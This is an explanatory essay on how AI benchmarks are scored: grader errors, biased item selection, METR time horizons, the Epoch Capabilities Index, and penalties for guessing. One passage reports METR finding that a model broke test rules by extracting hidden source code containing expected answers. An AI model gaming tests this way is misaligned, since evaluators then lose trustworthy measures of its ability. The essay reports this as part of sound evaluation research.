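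Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports the results of replacing the grader and re-scoring all 3,751 models. Models gained an average of 61 problems, or 4.66 points, but scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled. DeepSeek models gained so much because they usually put the answer in a box that the old grader could not read. The top 20 on MATH-Hard changed substantially. On the overall leaderboard, which combines several tests, the top four stayed in place, but many models further down rose by 200 places or more.

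Algebra scores rose the most under the new grader, by 8.27 points, probably because algebra answers are often sets or matrices, which the old grader handled badly. An inspector could not have found this fault by reading only the problems and their answers, and the response table would not have shown the cause either. A method that infers difficulty from failures would have treated those problems as mathematically harder than they were and given extra credit to models whose answers happened to suit the old grader.

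### Items chosen because a panel failed them

Questions can be sound and reliably graded but still be unfair to particular models. Suppose two equally good models each fail a random 30% of a pool of questions, independently of each other. If the test's makers keep only the questions the first model failed, that model scores 0% on the finished test, while the second scores about 70%.

M-GATE, a test of whether models can spot grammatical errors in 30 languages, has a milder form of this problem. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) explain that professional linguists wrote sentences and tried each one on a panel of five models. A sentence qualified only if at least two models misjudged it. Two other linguists then checked each qualifying sentence without seeing which models had misjudged it, and about 83% passed. For each language, the researchers chose 50 correct and 50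 incorrect sentences, giving priority to those that the most panel models had misjudged.

At the time of selection, the five models could therefore average at most 60% on the test, however capable they were, and a coin toss would average 50%. They are at the bottom of the finished leaderboard's grammar ranking. The researchers expected this, and had left the strongest models off the panel so that the test would not be built around those models' weaknesses.

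To measure the bias, Burkert and colleagues re-scored the models on sentences that had qualified without counting the panel model from a given family. Scores range from -1 to 1, with 0 for chance, and the best model in the study reached only 0.36. Relative to the other models, Meta's models gained 0.11, DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07, Google's gained 0.02, and OpenAI's lost 0.01. Two newer xAI models had the same handicap as the xAI model on the panel, although nobody had used them to choose sentences. Excluding the panel models from the leaderboard would therefore not have removed the bias.

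Humanity's Last Exam also used a panel of models, so its scores may understate those models' abilities relative to later ones. Difficulty weights can produce the same bias without excluding any items. If the weights are based on which items one group of models failed, those models and their relatives will tend to do badly on the most heavily weighted items. Phang and colleagues found a similar effect when they used one model's features to filter a test. Organisers could calculate each model family's weights from other families' results, but the scores would then no longer be strictly comparable because each family would have its own weights.

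### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to audit the items before weighting them, but this takes a lot of expert time. The first OpenAI audit required at least 828 reviews for 138 tasks, and the human part of the second required 1,430 reviews. AI agents can do some of this work. In the second audit, they found most of the same broad faults as the engineers but classed 49 fewer tasks as broken.

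An audit can also introduce a bias if reviewers inspect only the items that one model failed. Their corrections can raise that model's score but will rarely lower it, because any faulty items it passed stay in the test. Reviewers could reduce this bias by also checking a random sample of the items models passed. Organisers would then need to recalculate the difficulty of every repaired item. Otherwise, an item that was hard only because of its wrong label would keep its large weight.

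Reviewers must also decide what to do with questions they cannot confirm as sound or faulty. Zhai and colleagues argue that excluding a sound question is safer than including a faulty one, since exclusion mainly reduces coverage. But some subjects can lose more questions than others. Among the questions that failed their first check, those in physics, engineering and the humanities were much more likely to remain uncertain than those in mathematics. Leaving out all 689 uncertain questions would shift the exam towards subjects whose answers are easier to verify.

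Organisers can instead cap the weights, which takes almost no work and limits the damage from undetected errors. In the example of models X and Y, limiting a hard item to 1.5 times the weight of an easy one cuts the faulty items' share of the total weight from 13.3% to 10.9%, but the two models then tie. A cap reduces the credit for real success on hard items as much as the influence of errors, so a cap low enough to make errors harmless leaves a score close to plain accuracy.

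Another option is to drop items that strong models fail more often than weak ones, which item response theory calls negative discrimination. This needs no expert reviewers, but it misses faulty items that every model fails, such as programming tasks whose tests reject all reasonable solutions. It can also remove sound items by chance. Suppose that 10 strong models each have a 60% chance of solving an item and 10 weak models each have a 40% chance. The rule would discard about an eighth of such items, because the weak group would happen to solve them more often than the strong group.

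The rule also favors the models that already lead. If "strong" means having a high score on the same test, dropping the items that the leaders fail will raise their scores. It could also delete questions like the one about the pen and the coffee, if leading models share a weakness that some weaker models lack. Using the rule only to choose which items people inspect would avoid most of these losses, but it would bring back the cost of reviewers.

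## Public indices that use difficulty or penalise wrong answers

Evaluators already publish scores that take difficulty into account or treat a wrong answer as worse than no answer. The best known place models on a scale of difficulty and do not use the per-item difficulty weights that critics of accuracy proposed. People may adopt an index because its units are easy to understand, so the popularity of these scores is not evidence that they rank models better.

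### METR's time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the nonprofit METR, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

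METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then attempts every task six times. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length:

log-odds of success = a - b × log₂(task length)

The log-odds fall by b each time the length doubles. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that take people 30 minutes, ten that take 2 hours and ten that take 8 hours, and solves 8, 5 and 2 of them. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, even, and 1 to 4, so they halve with each doubling of length. The curve crosses 50% at 2 hours and 80% at 30 minutes, which are the model's 50% and 80% horizons.

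Two more invented models, J and K, attempt the same 30 tasks:

| Model | 30-minute tasks solved | 2-hour tasks solved | 8-hour tasks solved | Accuracy | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 9 | 7 | 2 | 60% | 3.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| K | 7 | 6 | 5 | 60% | 7.8 hours | 5 minutes |

J is like model X and K is like model Y. They have the same accuracy, but K has the longer 50% horizon because its success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. J has a much longer 80% horizon, although K's figure of 5 minutes is only a guess, since no task was that short. J suits someone who needs dependable help with short jobs, and K suits someone with 8-hour jobs who can check the results. Readers can make either choice from the two curves, but not from a single weighted average or a 50% horizon alone.

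J and K get different horizons only because each model has its own slope, b. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and compared this method with one that METR had also tried, in which all models share a slope. The shared slope predicted results on held-out tasks better by 11 of 12 measures, and it would give J and K the same horizon. The horizon is in a more meaningful unit than accuracy, but with a shared slope it always ranks models that attempt the same tasks by the share they solve, for the same reason that the Rasch model does.

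METR weights its tasks, but not by difficulty, so an 8-hour task gets no extra weight for being long. Its 228 tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks, and each task's weight is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family of one, instead of 16 times as much, which keeps large families from dominating the result.

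### Whether human time measures difficulty for models

Difficulty scores based on models' failures can change whenever someone adds a model to the pool. Human completion times avoid this problem, but they are useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

METR's tasks are mostly harder for models when they take people longer. *BRIDGE* (2026) used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from models' results alone, and found that the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty. But tasks that take people a similar time can still differ in difficulty for a model. According to METR, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

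Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for models, with almost no relationship between length and difficulty. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When they replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, their predictions improved, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They also suggest plotting a model's chance of success at several task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, to show where a longer horizon reflects a real change in what the model can do.

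Outside software, a scale of this kind can work badly. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly. The note also describes an OpenAI finding that price did not correlate with a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, even though a job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes. Weighting those jobs by price on a leaderboard would therefore have treated the expensive ones as harder without any basis.

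### Too few long tasks

The strongest models now solve most of METR's tasks, so their horizons depend on a small number of long ones. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least 8 hours, from 14 to 31. People had completed only 5 of those 31 under timed conditions, so the other 26 times are estimates.

The new tasks changed some horizons considerably. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6. But the seven models for which METR lists both old and new estimates stayed in the same order, so the ranking was more reliable than the scores, as with contaminated benchmarks.

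The ranking of closely matched models is still uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the new tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. Comparisons between two models have somewhat less error, but METR advises against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

The human times also add uncertainty. METR averages only the successful attempts and treats the average as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons without these simplifications. Including the failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, and allowing for uncertainty in the times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. The estimated time for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the time horizon is better evidence about the rate of progress than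 about any one model.

By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A month later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ran into a different problem. The model often broke the rules, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depended on how METR scored these runs:

| Treatment of runs that broke the rules | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
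|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Leaving out the runs also removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. When a few hard tasks have this much influence, what counts as solving them can matter more than the choice of formula. The same would be true of a score that gave hard items large weights.

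METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, where Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the updated task set includes much longer tasks. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

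### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 existing benchmarks and, unlike METR's measure, doesn't need human times for every task. It uses the two-parameter curve from item response theory, but treats a whole benchmark as a single test question. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which corresponds to discrimination. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all these values together, choosing those that best fit the scores. Results from models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark show how far apart the two are in difficulty, so a model tested only on the easy one can be compared with a model tested only on the hard one. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative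 to these two.

For example, suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 and difficulties of 130 and 150. One model scores 80% on the easier benchmark, which implies a capability of about 144. Another scores 40% on the harder one, which implies about 146. The second model therefore ranks higher, whereas an average of raw scores would place it far below the first. In practice, Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model.

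When all models take the same tests, a benchmark's slope matters more than its difficulty, as with single items. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. A model needs to gain about 13 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. If the two benchmarks' scores were equally noisy, an ARC-AGI score would give about seven times as much information about a model whose capability is near 145.4. Epoch AI also writes that results on harder benchmarks are more informative about general capability, but this holds only for models strong enough to score well above zero on them.

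Epoch AI fits the ECI to each model's total score on each benchmark, and those totals usually give every item the same weight, so the index doesn't address the original complaint about easy and hard items. If X scores 78% on a benchmark and Y scores 74%, that benchmark will count in X's favour, even if Y solved five times as many of its hard items. The index can reflect Y's strength only if some other benchmark consists mostly of hard items. Totals are practical to use because developers often publish them without the models' answers to individual questions.

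A model's place also depends on what the benchmarks cover and on who reports the results. A specialised model can get a low ECI despite being excellent in its own field, so Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Developers may publish only their most flattering results, a problem Epoch AI reduces by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards. Developers may also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI has some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more, so the index may understate the gap between those models and proprietary ones.

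*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the original version of the method. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in such rankings, funded the paper and some of its researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch AI controls the index. When the index launched, 5 points of ECI corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The agreement is reassuring, but it is weak evidence for either measure because newer models do better on almost every test.

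### A benchmark with difficulty-weighted accuracy

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models make up facts and reports a score called "weighted accuracy". Its program picks a random subject, such as a person or a painting, from the public database Wikidata and asks the model for a short overview that includes three particular facts, such as a birthplace or an occupation. The model earns one point for each correct fact, or one point out of three if it says it doesn't know the subject.

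Each run has 150 new questions, so some runs are harder than others. The researchers estimate a question's difficulty from how well known the subject is and how obscure the requested facts are. They multiply the model's accuracy for the whole run by the run's difficulty and divide by the average difficulty of all runs. If a run is 4% harder than average, an accuracy of 45% becomes 46.8%.

This adjustment differs from the weighted accuracy that critics of leaderboards proposed, because a hard question counts no more than an easy one within the same run. It is meant to make runs comparable, as an examiner might adjust marks when one year's exam is harder than the last.

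Across 25 models, with ten runs each, the adjustment had little effect. The mean went from 45.30% to 45.25%, which is unsurprising because the method divides by the average difficulty. The standard deviation between runs of the same model fell from 2.57 to 2.45 points. If this variation comes mostly from the choice of questions, adding about 15 questions to each run would have reduced it as much. The gain may be small partly because the difficulty estimates are rough. Their Kendall's tau with the scores on individual questions was only -0.30, while an ideal measure would be close to -1.

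The adjustment also left the ranking almost unchanged. The paper doesn't list each model's unadjusted accuracy, but its rates of declined and incorrect answers are enough to estimate it. These estimates average 45.4%, close to the reported mean. The published scores reverse the estimated order of only 2 of the 300 pairs of models, for a tau of about 0.99, and the two models in each of those pairs are less than a point apart. So although KGHaluBench weights accuracy by difficulty, it isn't an example of weighting that reveals a better model.

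### Why accuracy rewards guessing

KGHaluBench gives a point for declining to answer, which affects its ranking far more than the difficulty adjustment does. This rule responds to an argument that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, made in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Under ordinary accuracy, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The paper compares two hypothetical models with the same knowledge, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The second scores higher, although it gives users more false information.

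Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers argue that developers encourage such guessing when they tune models to do well on benchmarks that reward it. They want organisers to change how the main benchmarks score uncertainty, because they doubt that a few extra tests for made-up facts would outweigh all the leaderboards that reward guessing.

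A penalty for wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and declining earns 0. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). That threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 point and 75% with a penalty of 3. A model can apply the threshold reliably only if it is given the penalty.

For the film-review classifiers, which had to label every review, a uniform penalty could not change the order. It can once models may decline, because two models with the same accuracy can then have different numbers of wrong answers:

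score = (1 + c) × accuracy + c × share declined - c

With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, a less accurate model moves ahead if its share of declined questions is higher by more than twice the gap in accuracy. For example, a model that is 5 points less accurate moves ahead if its share of declined questions is more than 10 points higher. This can happen even when all questions have equal weight.

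Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched its Omniscience Index in November 2025. The index added a point for each right answer to a factual question, subtracted a point for each wrong one, and left the score unchanged when a model declined to answer. Scores could range from -100 to 100, and a model that gave as many wrong answers as right ones scored zero.

KGHaluBench's published rates show how much such a rule can matter. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, gave responses that matched the subject of the question equally often, 38.8% of the time. They behaved very differently when they didn't recognise the subject:

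| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 31.2% | 2.5% |
| Responses that didn't match the subject | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| Requested facts given correctly (estimate) | 18.4% | 18.7% |
| KGHaluBench's weighted accuracy | 28.9% | 19.5% |
| Right minus wrong, as a percentage of all requested facts (estimate) | -32 | -60 |

The two models knew about the same amount, and a leaderboard that counted only correct facts would rank Gemma slightly ahead. Llama leads clearly under either rule that treats declining to answer differently from answering wrongly. It would be the better source for most users, since it made things up about half as often.

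Across all 25 models, ranking by right minus wrong answers instead of by the share of facts given correctly reverses about 52 of the 300 pairs, for a tau of 0.65 between the two rankings. GPT-4.1 drops from first place to third, and GPT-5, which had almost as many facts right but declined to answer 10% of the questions, rises from second to first. Llama-3.1-405B, which declined 38%, rises from 15th to 6th. EIP's difficulty weights produced much smaller shifts.

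The KGHaluBench results don't predict the order of models on the Omniscience Index. KGHaluBench counts omitted facts as wrong, so the calculation penalises omissions as well as false statements. The models were also instructed to decline if they didn't know the subject well enough, but were not told of any penalty. A model that usually guesses might decline more often if told that wrong answers would lower its score.

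Rewarding models for declining to answer can favour less useful models. GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-mini declined nearly half. Robertson and colleagues warn that declining so many questions makes a model much less useful. A program that declined every question would score 33% under their rule, ahead of six of the 25 models. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, it would score zero, ahead of 12 of them, including GPT-4.1-mini, which gave almost half the requested facts correctly.

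The size of the penalty should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A doctor checking a drug dose may prefer no answer to one that is 80% likely to be right, while a quiz player loses nothing by guessing. Evaluators can publish the shares of right, wrong and declined answers next to the combined score, so users can apply a penalty that suits their own work.
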